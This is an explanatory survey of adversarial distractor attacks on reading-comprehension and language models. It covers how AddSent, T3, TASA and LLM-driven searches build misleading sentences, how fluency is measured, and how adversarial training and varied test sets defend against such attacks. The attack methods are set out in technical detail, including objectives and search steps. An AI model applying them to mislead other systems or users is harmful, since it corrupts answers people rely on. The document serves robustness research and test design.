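*Perplexity* depends on how well a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 33 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens. Cao and colleagues measured an average of 33.25 for unaltered SQuAD passages, using a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Lower values count as more fluent, but perplexity measures how predictable the text is, so a sentence can score well because it repeats an earlier one, or poorly because it contains a rare name, even if it is well written.

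Another measure is the number of grammar errors per 100 tokens. Cao and colleagues counted errors with LanguageTool, a grammar checker, which found 2.39 per 100 tokens in unaltered SQuAD passages. That is about three errors in a passage of average length, even though the passages come from edited Wikipedia articles. It found 20.48 per 100 tokens in unaltered passages from another test set, Natural Questions, probably because it flagged formatting as errors. Only the increase over the original text is therefore informative.

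People can also judge fluency directly. If they choose the more fluent of two versions, their choice doesn't show how fluent either one is, so the chosen version may still be gibberish. A rating scale avoids this problem. *SentAttack* (2026) has a language model rate each text from 1 (almost incomprehensible) to 5 (perfectly fluent) and tells it to ignore the meaning and whether the text is an attack. For *D-GEN* (2025), a system that writes wrong options for multiple-choice questions, human evaluators rate fluency and distracting ability separately. One set of options, "French", "Italian" and "Spanish" for a question about a German sentence, got the top rating on both.

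### How a long passage hides a bad sentence

Cao and colleagues report the perplexity of the whole altered passage, which says little about the inserted sentence. If the passage *p* has *N*ₚ tokens and the sentence *s* has *N*ₛ, the combined perplexity is a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{PPL}(p+s) = \text{PPL}(p)^{\frac{N_p}{N_p+N_s}} \times \text{PPL}(s \mid p)^{\frac{N_s}{N_p+N_s}}$$

The last factor uses the perplexity of the inserted sentence, measured with the passage as context. If a designer adds a 12-token sentence with a perplexity of 400 to a 140-token passage with a perplexity of 33, the perplexity of the whole text rises only to about 40. In a 700-token passage, the same sentence raises it to about 34, a change that could easily go unnoticed.

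The published figures show this effect. T3 adds about 12 tokens to a passage, and the average SQuAD passage in Cao and colleagues' experiments has 137. When the target was BERT, T3 raised the average perplexity from 33.25 to 44.45. Working backwards through the formula gives a perplexity of around 1,200 for the inserted sentences. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over many passages as if they came from a single one.

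Perplexity measured over a whole passage can hide a disfluent distractor if the passage is long. With T3, it rose only from 22.50 to 22.86 on NewsQA, where passages average 599 tokens, and from 24.42 to 24.49 on TriviaQA, where they average 784. Even a 12-token sentence with a perplexity of 1,200 would have added less than 2 points on either test set. Grammar errors per 100 tokens have the same weakness, since two extra errors change the rate less in a longer text. A designer who wants to know whether a distractor is fluent should score it separately from the passage.

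### T3: changing a sentence through its parse tree

T3 looks for a misleading sentence by changing numbers instead of swapping words. It uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one turns a sentence into numbers and the other turns the numbers back into a sentence. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 500,000 Yelp reviews. The attack on a SQuAD question has four steps:

1. **Write a seed sentence.** A program turns the question into a statement and inserts a fake answer. "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989."
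2. **Encode it.** A parser arranges the words in a tree according to which word depends on which. The encoder works from the outermost words up to the main verb, and gives each word a list of 300 numbers that also reflects the words below it. The list at the root therefore represents the whole sentence.
3. **Change the numbers.** Gradient descent makes small adjustments that push the model towards the wrong answer.
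4. **Decode the result.** The decoder starts at the root and goes down the same tree, choosing one word at each point. In this example, the new sentence is "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988."

If *z* is the encoding and *z*\* the change to it, the third step minimises

$$\lVert z^* \rVert + c\, f(z + z^*)$$

The first term keeps the change small, so that the new sentence stays close to the seed. The second is low when the attack works, and *c* sets the balance between them. A SQuAD model gives every position in the text one score for being the start of the answer and another for being the end. The function *f* compares the scores of the positions the attacker wants with the highest scores anywhere else:

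$$f = \sum_{j \in \{\text{start},\, \text{end}\}} \max\left(\ell_j - Z_j(t_j),\ -\kappa\right)$$

Here *Z*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ) is the score of the target position and ℓⱼ is the best score of any other position. Once the target leads by the margin κ at both ends, a larger lead does not help the attack. Choosing a single word at each point would give no gradient, so the search uses weighted mixtures of words and picks single words only at the end. The search can also hold the fake answer fixed so that decoding does not change it.

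Wang and colleagues tested two versions. T3(SENT) changes only the numbers at the root, from which the decoder derives every word. T3(WORD) changes each word's numbers separately. For a seven-word seed, T3(SENT) can adjust 300 numbers and T3(WORD) 2,100. This lets T3(WORD) change one word without making the others fit. For a question about who announced Super Bowl 50, it produced "Donald Trump announces a games plays, with, plays in ultra bowls 40."

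Wang and colleagues compared the quality of the texts by showing crowdworkers 600 pairs made from the same passages and seeds. At least five people judged each pair. The table gives each version's share of the votes and the EM of two models. For T3, the attacker could use the model's gradients.

| Inserted text | Votes for better quality | BERT (EM) | BiDAF (EM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.2 | 60.0 |
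| T3(SENT) | 69.5% | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| T3(WORD) | 30.5% | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| AddSent | – | 46.8 | 25.3 |

T3(SENT), the version that people preferred, was a weaker attack than T3(WORD), by 19.8 points on BERT and 14.3 on BiDAF. It was also less likely to make the model give a chosen fake answer. BERT gave exactly that answer on 32.1% of questions with T3(SENT) and 43.4% with T3(WORD), and BiDAF did so on 53.3% and 71.2%, respectively.

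These results support a trade-off between fluency and attack strength in T3's two versions, but the votes don't show that T3(SENT) is fluent. Its output is often ungrammatical, as in "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985." AddSent doesn't use gradients, and crowdworkers corrected the grammar of its sentences, yet it lowered both models' scores slightly more than T3(SENT) did.

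The seed mattered even more than the choice between T3(SENT) and T3(WORD). Using T3(WORD) with the same number of search steps, Wang and colleagues reduced BERT to 29.3 EM when the seed came from the question, compared with 50.6 for a seed based on the answer sentence and 67.9 for a random sentence. A designer who made T3 more fluent and changed the seed at the same time could easily attribute the seed's effect to fluency.

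### TASA: rewording one sentence and adding another

TASA, the attack by Cao and colleagues, also changes the original passage. It first replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, so that "his patented AC induction motor" becomes "Nikola Tesla's patented AC induction motor". The program can then edit each sentence without needing the surrounding text to interpret it.

It then rewords the sentence that contains the answer. The words to replace are content words that also occur in the question, apart from the answer itself. To find out which of these matter most, TASA hides each word *x* in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls:

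$$I(x) = P(a \mid p, q) - P(a \mid p \text{ with } x \text{ hidden}, q)$$

The program tries synonyms, starting with the most important word, and keeps the five versions that lower the probability most. It makes at most five replacements and can stop earlier if the probability has fallen far enough. "Tesla investigated..." might become "Tesla looked into...", which is a weaker match for a question containing "investigated".

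The distractor is a copy of the original answer sentence with a fake answer. It keeps the words that the original shares with the question, and the program tries 20 random replacements of the same type for each other name or noun. The program again keeps the most damaging versions at each step, then adds the most damaging one to the end of the passage. The altered passage contains a true answer sentence that matches the question less well than before and a false one that matches it as well as the original did.

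Between these two stages, a filter checks the reworded sentences. Besides checking that the question still has an answer, it uses a quality score to compare the new sentence *s* with the original answer sentence *s*ₐ:

$$U(s) = \text{similarity}(s, s_a) - \frac{\text{PPL}(s)}{\text{PPL}(s_a)}$$

Similarity measures how close two sentences are in meaning. The program keeps a sentence if *U* is at least −2, which is a lenient limit because a reworded sentence with a similarity of 0.9 can have up to 2.9 times the perplexity of the original and still pass.

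Removing the quality score lowered BERT's EM from 40.1 to 38.7, but it raised grammar errors from 2.98 to 3.36 per 100 tokens and perplexity from 41.15 to 44.46. Keeping the score therefore weakens the attack by about 1.4 EM points in exchange for somewhat cleaner text.

The filter checks only the reworded sentence, not the distractor. In 40.9% of the SQuAD examples that TASA made for BERT, the program found nothing to reword and only added a distractor, so the filter had nothing to check. The filter's small effect on attack strength is therefore evidence about rewording, and doesn't show how much weaker the attack would be if distractors had to be fluent.

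Rewording also causes most of the loss of fluency. The table shows BERT's results on SQuAD under TASA and the attacks Cao and colleagues compared it with, including TextFooler, which only swaps words for near-synonyms. The last column gives the average rank human annotators assigned to the three automatic attacks on the same questions, from 1 (best text) to 3 (worst).

| Attack | EM | Grammar errors per 100 tokens | Perplexity | Human rank |
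|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 2.39 | 33.25 | – |
| AddSent | 57.8 | 2.47 | 33.98 | – |
| TextFooler | 67.2 | 2.95 | 44.84 | 1.52 |
| T3 | 71.6 | 3.48 | 44.45 | 2.64 |
| TASA | 40.1 | 2.98 | 41.15 | 1.83 |
| TASA, distractor only | 59.6 | 2.73 | 35.89 | – |
| TASA, rewording only | 54.1 | 3.03 | 53.39 | – |

Perplexity was higher with rewording alone than under the full attack, partly because every passage in the rewording-only row contains a reworded sentence, while many in the full attack don't. The distractor may also lower the full attack's average, because it nearly copies a sentence GPT-2 has just processed and so is easy to predict. In TASA's attack on BiDAF using HotpotQA, another question set, the altered passages even had a lower average perplexity than the originals (15.31 compared with 17.01), which doesn't mean that TASA improved the writing.

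Which attack is more fluent also depends on the measure. TASA has lower perplexity than TextFooler, but people ranked TextFooler's text higher, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two ranks do not overlap. The grammar checker's results put the attacks in the same order as the human ranking, although TASA and TextFooler are almost tied. T3 and TextFooler have nearly the same perplexity, yet people ranked T3 far lower. If these three attacks are typical, a designer can't rely on perplexity alone to predict how readers will judge a text's fluency.

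### Is there a general trade-off?

There is a simple mathematical argument for one. Let *A* be the set of all strings that a search may use, and let *G* be the grammatical strings among them. Every string in *G* is also in *A*, so the most damaging string in *A* must be at least as damaging as the best one in *G*:

$$\min_{s \in A} F1(s) \leq \min_{s \in G} F1(s)$$

This guarantees an attack at least as strong only if *A* contains all of *G* and the search finds the best string in each set. Removing TASA's quality score fits the first condition well, since it only adds candidates, and the attack did become slightly stronger. T3(WORD), which has more numbers to adjust than T3(SENT), is also stronger. Letting the search choose the fake answer has a similar effect. BERT scored 29.3 EM when Wang and colleagues let T3(WORD) alter the answer during the search, and 43.2 when they fixed the answer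 in advance.

The ungrammatical attacks in Jia and Liang's experiments, AddAny and AddCommon, have restricted vocabularies, so they cannot generate every sentence that AddSent can. AddAny can use only common words and words from the question, so it could not have produced AddSent's distractor about "Champ Bowl XXXIV". AddCommon cannot use the question's rarer words. Although it can ignore grammar and query the model thousands of times, AddCommon was a weaker attack than AddSent, leaving four models with an average F1 of 46.1, compared with 31.3 for AddSent. Losing the words that tie a distractor to the question evidently weakened the attack more than ignoring grammar strengthened it.

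The second condition can also fail, because real searches find good strings but not necessarily the best ones. Wang and colleagues replaced T3's tree-based autoencoder with one that processes a sentence as a sequence, without grammatical constraints. BiDAF's EM was 51.3 under this attack, compared with 29.3 under T3(SENT) and 15.0 under T3(WORD), so here the tree made the attack stronger as well as helping with grammar. The sequence autoencoder was also worse at reconstructing sentences from their numerical encodings, so its changes to the encodings may not have led to useful changes in the words.

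Contrary to expectation, the more fluent of two separate methods can also be the stronger attack. In Cao and colleagues' table, TASA is both more fluent and stronger than T3. The comparison is not entirely fair to T3, because TASA also rewords the passage, but TASA's distractor alone still did better than T3 on every measure in the table. It left BERT at 59.6 EM, 12 points lower than T3 did, with fewer grammar errors and lower perplexity.

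However, T3's result in this comparison is surprisingly weak. Cao and colleagues ran it without access to the model's internals and acknowledge that their settings differed from the original ones. Wang and colleagues had also tried T3(WORD) without this access, by reusing sentences found against other models. Even the weakest of these attacks lowered BERT to 52.8 EM, far below the 71.6 in the table. TASA's advantage also disappears on NewsQA, which has longer passages. BERT scored 39.5 there with T3 and 39.6 with the full TASA attack, and the two sets of passages had the same average perplexity.

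AddSent's place in the table also needs correcting. Its score comes from 3,560 passages, but Jia and Liang used only 1,000 questions, so Cao and colleagues seem to have counted each version of a passage separately instead of keeping the worst answer to each question. Wang and colleagues report 46.8 EM for BERT under AddSent. If the table used that score, the human-corrected sentences would be both more fluent and more damaging than TASA's distractor alone.

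### Why AddSent and AddAny cannot settle the matter

AddAny left the same four models 24.6 points lower than AddSent did. Dropping the requirement that sentences be grammatical may not account for all of this difference, because AddAny also makes far more queries and uses the model's probabilities. A search for grammatical sentences with the same access might close much of the gap.

The order reverses when the distractors are transferred to other models, where AddSent's sentences lower scores more than AddAny's strings. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar either, because AddSent's sentences also contain a fake answer and make a coherent claim.

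Bad grammar might itself mislead a model, or allowing it might simply give a search more strings to try. The evidence favours the second explanation. Random common words did almost no harm to the models that Blohm and colleagues tested until a search began to choose among them. Ungrammatical text can still have some effect without a search. *Llama See, Llama Do* reports that language models give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt, even when that earlier text consists of random tokens. A search can exploit this effect, but it does not make bad grammar an advantage in itself.

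A better experiment would use AddSent's own procedure to test each question with one raw sentence and one version of it corrected by crowdworkers. This would keep the content, most of the words and the number of tries the same. If the corrected sentence lowered scores as much as the raw one, then correcting the grammar did not weaken the attack in that test. Jia and Liang report scores only for the corrected sentences. Nizar and Kobren ran the attack without crowdworkers, but they also had fewer versions of each distractor to choose from, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of grammar.

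### Distractors written by language models

Current language models make this problem easier because they can produce many fluent candidates. The designer can then limit the search to good sentences and still have plenty to choose from. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach on multiple-choice questions.

For each wrong option, their program prompts a language model to add context to the question that could make that option more attractive. It then tests the target model five times on each new version. It puts versions that lower the number of correct answers at the front of the queue and adds more text to them. It counts the attack as successful when all five answers are wrong. Another check rejects additions that change the meaning of the question or make it more than ten times as long.

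For example, one question asks how drinking coffee affects your growth, and the correct option is that it doesn't. The program added a statement that excessive caffeine in adolescence "may interfere with bone density" and a sentence about teenage diet. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, then answered that coffee would prevent you from growing taller. The additions are easy to read.

Seven models answered an average of 84.3% of the original questions correctly. Distractors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a single prompt lowered this to 77.4%, while the search lowered it to 32.3%. Both methods aim for coherent text, so most of the extra 45-point drop probably comes from selection and repeated additions, not from a loss of fluency. The search also lowered the accuracy of strong models, with GPT-4o falling from 94.0% to 39.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.9% to 49.5%.

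Length complicates this result. About 70% of the altered questions from OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, were more than five times as long as the originals. Huang and colleagues also tested questions that Claude had made wordier but not deliberately distracting, and average accuracy was 75.7%. This is slightly lower than with the distractors from a single prompt, so those distractors may have done no more harm than extra words. Length alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 32.3%, but the comparison is weaker because we don't know whether the wordier questions were as long as the searched ones. Human reviewers found that the answer remained the same in at least 91% of cases on each test set. Huang and colleagues do not report a perplexity or grammar score, so the only evidence that the searched text is fluent is how they produced it and the examples they give.

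Most papers that report both attack strength and fluency study attacks other than inserted sentences. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* compares ways of rewording a question without changing its meaning. The method with the highest success rate on most models and test sets also produced questions with low perplexity. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) likewise finds that questions reworded by a language model have lower perplexity than the originals, while typing errors raise it. It therefore does not attribute the accuracy lost on reworded questions to high perplexity.

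Limiting the word pool can also improve fluency with little loss of attack strength. *DeRAG* (2025) describes a search for strings that, when added to a query, make a search system return the wrong documents. On one test set, cutting the pool from 30,522 tokens to 500 lowered the average negative log-probability per token from 8.78 to 7.13, with a negligible effect on attack success according to the paper. Perplexity therefore fell from about 6,500 to 1,250, but the strings were still far from normal prose.

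Perplexity is even less useful for detecting adversarial passages written by language models. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 13.1 for adversarial passages and 13.3 for ordinary ones on HotpotQA. On a set of financial texts, the averages were 11.4 and 20.1, so the adversarial passages were more fluent by this measure.

When fluency is roughly constant, content still makes a large difference to attack strength, as it did among the four kinds of passage that Claude wrote for Amiraz and colleagues. Ghaffari and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly by hiding a numeric code among records in the same format. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the other records had a clearly different label, such as "backup code". When one of fifty records was easy to confuse with the correct one, accuracy fell by about a third. When all fifty were confusable, the model failed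 all 15 trials, though the exact rates are uncertain with so few trials.

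## Position, repeated patterns and training on distractors

If every altered passage ends with its distractor, a model can learn to recognise the distractor by its position, without comparing it with the question. Researchers found this when they tried to make models more robust by training them on distractors. Their experiments also show which other regularities in a test set a model can exploit.

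### Where the sentence stands

Jia and Liang put the distractor at the end of the passage. They could have put it at the start, but they had a reason to avoid the middle, where an inserted sentence can change what a later word refers to. The first sentence of one of their passages says that Nikola Tesla's uncles helped him leave Gospić for Prague, and the next says that "he arrived too late" to enrol at the university. If a designer inserted "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" between these two sentences, "he" would seem to mean Tadakatsu, and the correct answer to a question about who arrived too late might change. The inserted sentence would do less damage at the start of the passage, though readers might take it for a topic sentence.

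Wang and colleagues used sentences from their T3 attack to measure the effect of position. They found the sentences by attacking one BERT model, then inserted them at different places in the passages given to a second BERT with the same design but different parameters. The table shows the second model's F1. BERT's F1 on the unaltered passages is about 88.6.

| Attack | End | Middle | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
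| T3(WORD) | 36.4 | 43.4 | 36.3 |
| T3(SENT) | 52.0 | 56.7 | 47.0 |

Distractors in the middle did the least harm, though they still lowered BERT's score by more than 30 points. Broken references cannot explain this result, because they would make the passage harder to read and lower the score. The search had also optimized the distractors for the end of the passage, which could have made them less effective in the middle, but they worked at least as well at the start. Wang and colleagues infer that BERT attends more to the start and end of a passage than to the middle.

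Other models do not share this pattern. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested a version of BiDAF with ELMo and a component that relates the words of the passage to each other. It scored 42.5 F1 with AddSent's distractors at the end, 41.5 with them at the start and 40.5 with them at random places. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, found that distractors reduced accuracy least at the start of the prompt, by an average of 48.7%, compared with 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. Their distractors were unrelated tasks rather than sentences in a passage, so the result may not apply to reading comprehension.

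Position may also influence which wrong answer a model gives. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the inserted text and the wrong answers it caused. More than two thirds of these answers overlapped with the inserted text, and the others tended to be close to it.

### What BiDAF learned from AddSent

An obvious defence against distractors is to train the model on them. Jia and Liang could not afford to have crowdworkers correct a sentence for every question in SQuAD's training set, so they ran only the first three steps of AddSent and used the uncorrected sentences. They trained one BiDAF model on the original and altered examples and another on the original examples alone. The table shows both models' F1 scores.

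| Test | Trained on originals | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The extra training helped much less on AddSentMod than on AddSent. AddSentMod is a version of AddSent that puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The distractors are otherwise made in the same way. Without extra training, the model lost 41.0 points on AddSent and 41.5 on AddSentMod. Retraining recovered 35.6 of those points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod.

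Jia and Liang suspect that the model had merely learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. But it probably didn't ignore every last sentence. SQuAD passages typically have three to seven sentences. If the answers are spread evenly over them, a model that always ignored the last one would miss at least a seventh of the answers on the ordinary test, but the retrained model lost only 0.7 points there. More likely, it learned to ignore a last sentence that had some other mark of a distractor, such as a familiar fake answer or a close resemblance to the question.

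### Varying the position and the fake answer

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so Jia and Liang's experiment cannot show which of them the retrained model depended on. Wang and Bansal separated the two with AddSentPrepend, which moves the distractor to the start but keeps the usual fake answers.

They also designed a more varied training set, AddSentDiverse, in which the distractor appears at a random place in the passage. The fake answer is a random answer of the right type from SQuAD's training data, so for a question about a city it can be any place that appears as an answer in that data.

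Random placement removes the information that position would otherwise give. Take a passage of four sentences in which each is equally likely to contain the answer. If the distractor always goes at the end, the fifth sentence is always false. If it goes into one of the five possible places at random, it comes last with probability 1/5. The true answer sentence comes last if it was last before and the distractor went somewhere else:

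$$P(\text{answer sentence is last}) = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{4}{5} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The last sentence is therefore as likely to contain the true answer as the fake one, and the same holds for every other position.

Wang and Bansal trained their BiDAF variant on three sets. In the two sets with distractors, altered examples made up 20% of the total. The table shows F1, counting only the worst answer when a question had several distractors.

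| Training set | No distractor | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | Random position | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

After training on AddSent, the model scored 32.7 points lower on AddSentMod than on AddSent. Moving the sentence accounts for 27.6 of these points and changing the fake answers for the other 5.1, so the model relied mostly on position. When the distractor was placed at random, 77% of this model's errors came from choosing an answer in the distractor. Training on AddSentDiverse instead lowered the AddSent score by 2.6 points but brought all four adversarial scores to between 76 and 78.

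Wang and Bansal then varied only where the distractors were placed. The table shows how models trained with each placement did when tested with distractors at the end and at the start.

| Position in training | F1, distractor at end | F1, distractor at start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| End | 79.5 | 52.0 |
| Middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

Training with distractors in the middle worked almost as well as placing them at random, although neither test puts distractors in the middle. The sentence number of the middle depends on the passage's length, so it gives the model a less reliable rule than "first" or "last".

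Wang and Bansal also tried to predict such results from the training positions. Let *X* be the distractor's position in training counted from the start, and *Y* its distance from the end, with 0 for the last sentence. Their measure of how strongly a model should suspect sentence *a* in a passage of *n* sentences, going by position alone, is

$$S(a) = P(X = a) + P(Y = n-a)$$

The sum can exceed 1, so it is best read as a relative score. Wang and Bansal used this measure to predict that a model trained with the distractor as the third sentence would do slightly better on distractors at the end than at the start. They predicted a much larger difference for a model trained with the distractor as the sixth sentence, which is often at or near the end of a SQuAD passage. The differences were 2.7 and 13.3 points, in line with both predictions.

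Varying the fake answers had a smaller effect. With random placement, a model trained on fixed fake answers scored 77.4 on AddSentPrepend and 73.7 on AddSentMod, which uses fake answers absent from that model's training data. A model trained on varied fake answers scored 77.5 and 77.1.

A further experiment gave the model two extra inputs for each word, indicating whether the other text (the question or the passage) contained a synonym or an opposite of it according to WordNet. This raised F1 on AddSent from 77.0 to 78.9 for the model trained on AddSentDiverse, and from 42.5 to 44.6 for the one trained on SQuAD alone. AddSent takes its opposites from WordNet, so the extra inputs flag exactly the words that the attack replaces. They might help less against opposites from another source.

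Of the roughly 138 wrong answers that this final model still gave on AddSent, 88 were to questions it also got wrong without a distractor, and 46, about a third, came from the inserted sentence. Some of those 46 sentences were malformed and actually answered the question.

### Training on text made to fool the model

All four of Wang and Bansal's adversarial tests use distractors like AddSent's. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on AddSentDiverse also helps against other kinds of distractors, and compared this training with a method that does not prescribe a type of distractor.

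Their method uses the model to produce its own training examples:

1. Insert ten artificial "words" between two sentences of a training passage. Each is a weighted mixture of the numerical representations of up to 200 real words.
2. Keep the model fixed and use gradients to adjust the weights. One part of the objective makes the model more likely to choose an answer inside the inserted text. Another makes it less likely to choose the correct answer.
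3. Replace each mixture with the real word that has the largest weight.
4. Retrain the model on the altered passages together with the originals, then repeat the process against the retrained model, up to five times.

The search also pushes some texts towards the wording of the question or the answer sentence and others away from it, to vary the examples. A typical text, "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality", made ERNIE 2.0 answer "lighter quality".

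The table gives the average change in F1, calculated from the published scores, for QANet, two sizes of BERT and ERNIE 2.0. AddAnyExtend is a version of AddAny with a larger word pool that includes words from the passage. AddAnsCtx repeats the answer sentence without its answer, and AddNegAns negates a fake answer.

| Test | AddSentDiverse | Liu and colleagues' method | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | +26.6 | +4.4 | +26.8 |
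| AddAny | +21.3 | +24.9 | +23.9 |
| AddAnyExtend | +4.6 | +11.2 | +9.8 |
| AddAnsCtx | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| AddNegAns | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.3 |

AddSentDiverse recovered about 80% of the F1 that the models had lost to AddSent, but only about 4% of what they had lost to AddAnsCtx. Across the last three rows, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 1.7 points for AddSentDiverse and 4.7 for their own method, and conclude that theirs is more general. However, most of their method's advantage comes from AddAnyExtend, whose strings resemble the gibberish used to train it, and it helped little against AddSent's grammatical sentences.

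The large gains on AddAny might not hold if its search were run again on the retrained models. Before the extra training, the base version of BERT scored 47.8 on Liu and colleagues' test, but Nizar and Kobren reduced a BERT model to 5.9 by running the search directly against it. The strings in that test were therefore probably fitted to other models, and BERT's score of 84.9 after training on AddSentDiverse was on those same strings.

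Variety in the training examples helped. For the base version of BERT, Liu and colleagues' method raised the average over the five tests from 59.0 to 73.0. Without the rule that varies how similar the inserted text is to the question and answer sentence, the average was 69.7. It fell further, to 64.1, when the search was no longer designed to make the model choose an answer inside the inserted text.

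### Training on questions that have no answer

A model can also be trained on misleading text without inserted sentences. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable but that the passage does not answer. To recognise these questions, a model has to detect small differences between the question and a similar sentence in the passage, and it has to do the same to reject an AddSent distractor.

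In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether this practice carries over. They trained BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. They then added one sentence, similar to those of AddOneSent, to passages with answerable questions. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost.

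| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, made to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 24.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 21.0 | 26.8 | 16.4 |
| SpanBERT | 22.9 | 26.8 | 15.5 |

Two of the three models seemed less robust after training on SQuAD 2.0, but the models often failed by marking a question unanswerable instead of giving a wrong answer. In one example, the correct answer was "Nevada" and the distractor offered "DartFord". RoBERTa answered "DartFord" after training on SQuAD 1.1, but marked the question unanswerable after training on SQuAD 2.0. Distractors made the SQuAD 2.0 version of RoBERTa switch from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of questions and to a wrong answer on 8.0%. The SQuAD 1.1 version, which did not have the "unanswerable" option, switched to a wrong answer on 24.5%.

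F1 gives no credit for a mistaken refusal or a false answer, although a user may prefer the refusal. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to refuse, all three models lost less than their counterparts trained on SQuAD 1.1. The comparison is fair when every test question has an answer, but someone using the model on real documents could not know when to remove the option.

The benefit extended to five other datasets, where models lost an average of 15.2 points after training on SQuAD 1.1 and 11.4 after training on SQuAD 2.0, again without the option to refuse. Scores on the unaltered passages were similar, at 54.5 and 53.7. HotpotQA was an exception, because the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost less there but still scored lower on average under attack.

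Tran and colleagues then designed an attack to find out why these models refuse so often. Their *negation attack* turns the question into a statement and puts "not" in front of an adjective. For example, one question asks what choice people typically leave independent to maintain a level of abstraction, and the answer is "encoding". The inserted sentence says the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". That sentence doesn't conflict with the correct answer, which is still in the passage.

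When the three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were again allowed to refuse, the attack lowered their F1 by 57 to 61 points. They changed from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of the questions. Tran and colleagues conclude that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and use it to decide whether the question has an answer, without properly checking the rest of the passage. This shortcut would work on SQuAD 2.0 if the most similar sentence there is usually enough to tell whether the question has an answer. Tran and colleagues do not report how models trained on SQuAD 1.1 did under the same attack, so the evidence that SQuAD 2.0 caused this behavior is incomplete.

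### What a test set has to vary

A designer can look for giveaways by asking how well a simple rule could find the distractors without the question. For AddSent, choosing the last sentence finds all of them, and a list of its 26 fake answers would find most. Placing distractors at random prevents the first rule from working, and drawing fake answers from the same pool as correct ones prevents the second, because an answer such as "Chicago" is then sometimes right.

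A sentence inserted at random may land in the middle of the passage, where it can change what a pronoun refers to. One solution is to use both ends of the passage and only those middle positions where a reviewer has checked that the references are unchanged. The designer should also report a score for each position. BERT and the reasoning models are weak at different positions, so a test that uses only one may favour one model over another for reasons unrelated to comprehension.

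Besides position and fake answers, resemblance to the question can give a distractor away. The distractor in AddSentDiverse is still an altered copy of the question, so a model could learn to distrust any sentence that resembles the question too closely. To detect this, test designers should remove the original answer sentence from some passages and insert one that closely matches the question and answers it correctly. A model that compares the details will still find the answer, but one that has learned to reject such sentences will fail.

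Even a well-varied test covers only the kinds of distractor its designer thought of. In training, a model can learn any rule that separates true from false answers in the examples, and several rules may work equally well there. Ignoring a suspicious last sentence and checking whether the names match both solve AddSent, but only checking the names solves AddSentMod. Neither rule is enough for AddAnsCtx, which has no fake answer to reject. A model can therefore score high on the attack used in training and barely improve on another. To measure general robustness, the designer has to keep some kinds of distractor out of the training data and, for attacks that use a search, rerun the search on the retrained model.

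## Wrong answer options, whole documents and embedded instructions

Misleading text can take forms other than a sentence in the passage. In a multiple-choice test, the designer can rewrite the wrong options. In a test with many documents, a whole document can mislead. A prompt for a language model may contain an old conversation or a remark that reads like an order. What makes an item fair and what a low score means depend on which form is used.

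### New wrong options for old questions

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvRACE, which consists of four altered versions of the 4,934 questions in the RACE test set. One question asks what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson, a town councillor, to do. The correct option is "provide money for a skateboard park".

The first version, AddSent, inserts two sentences into the passage. As in Jia and Liang's procedure, a program changes words in the question and turns it into a statement, but it completes the statement with one of the wrong options instead of an invented answer. One of the sentences for Everett's question is "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children." If the program finds no word to change, as happened for 28.9% of the questions, it adds "not". The program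 inserts the sentences at random positions and does not query a model to choose them.

CharSwap swaps neighbouring letters in words that matter to the question, for example changing "parking" to "pakring". It adds no misleading text, so it tests how well a model tolerates spelling errors.

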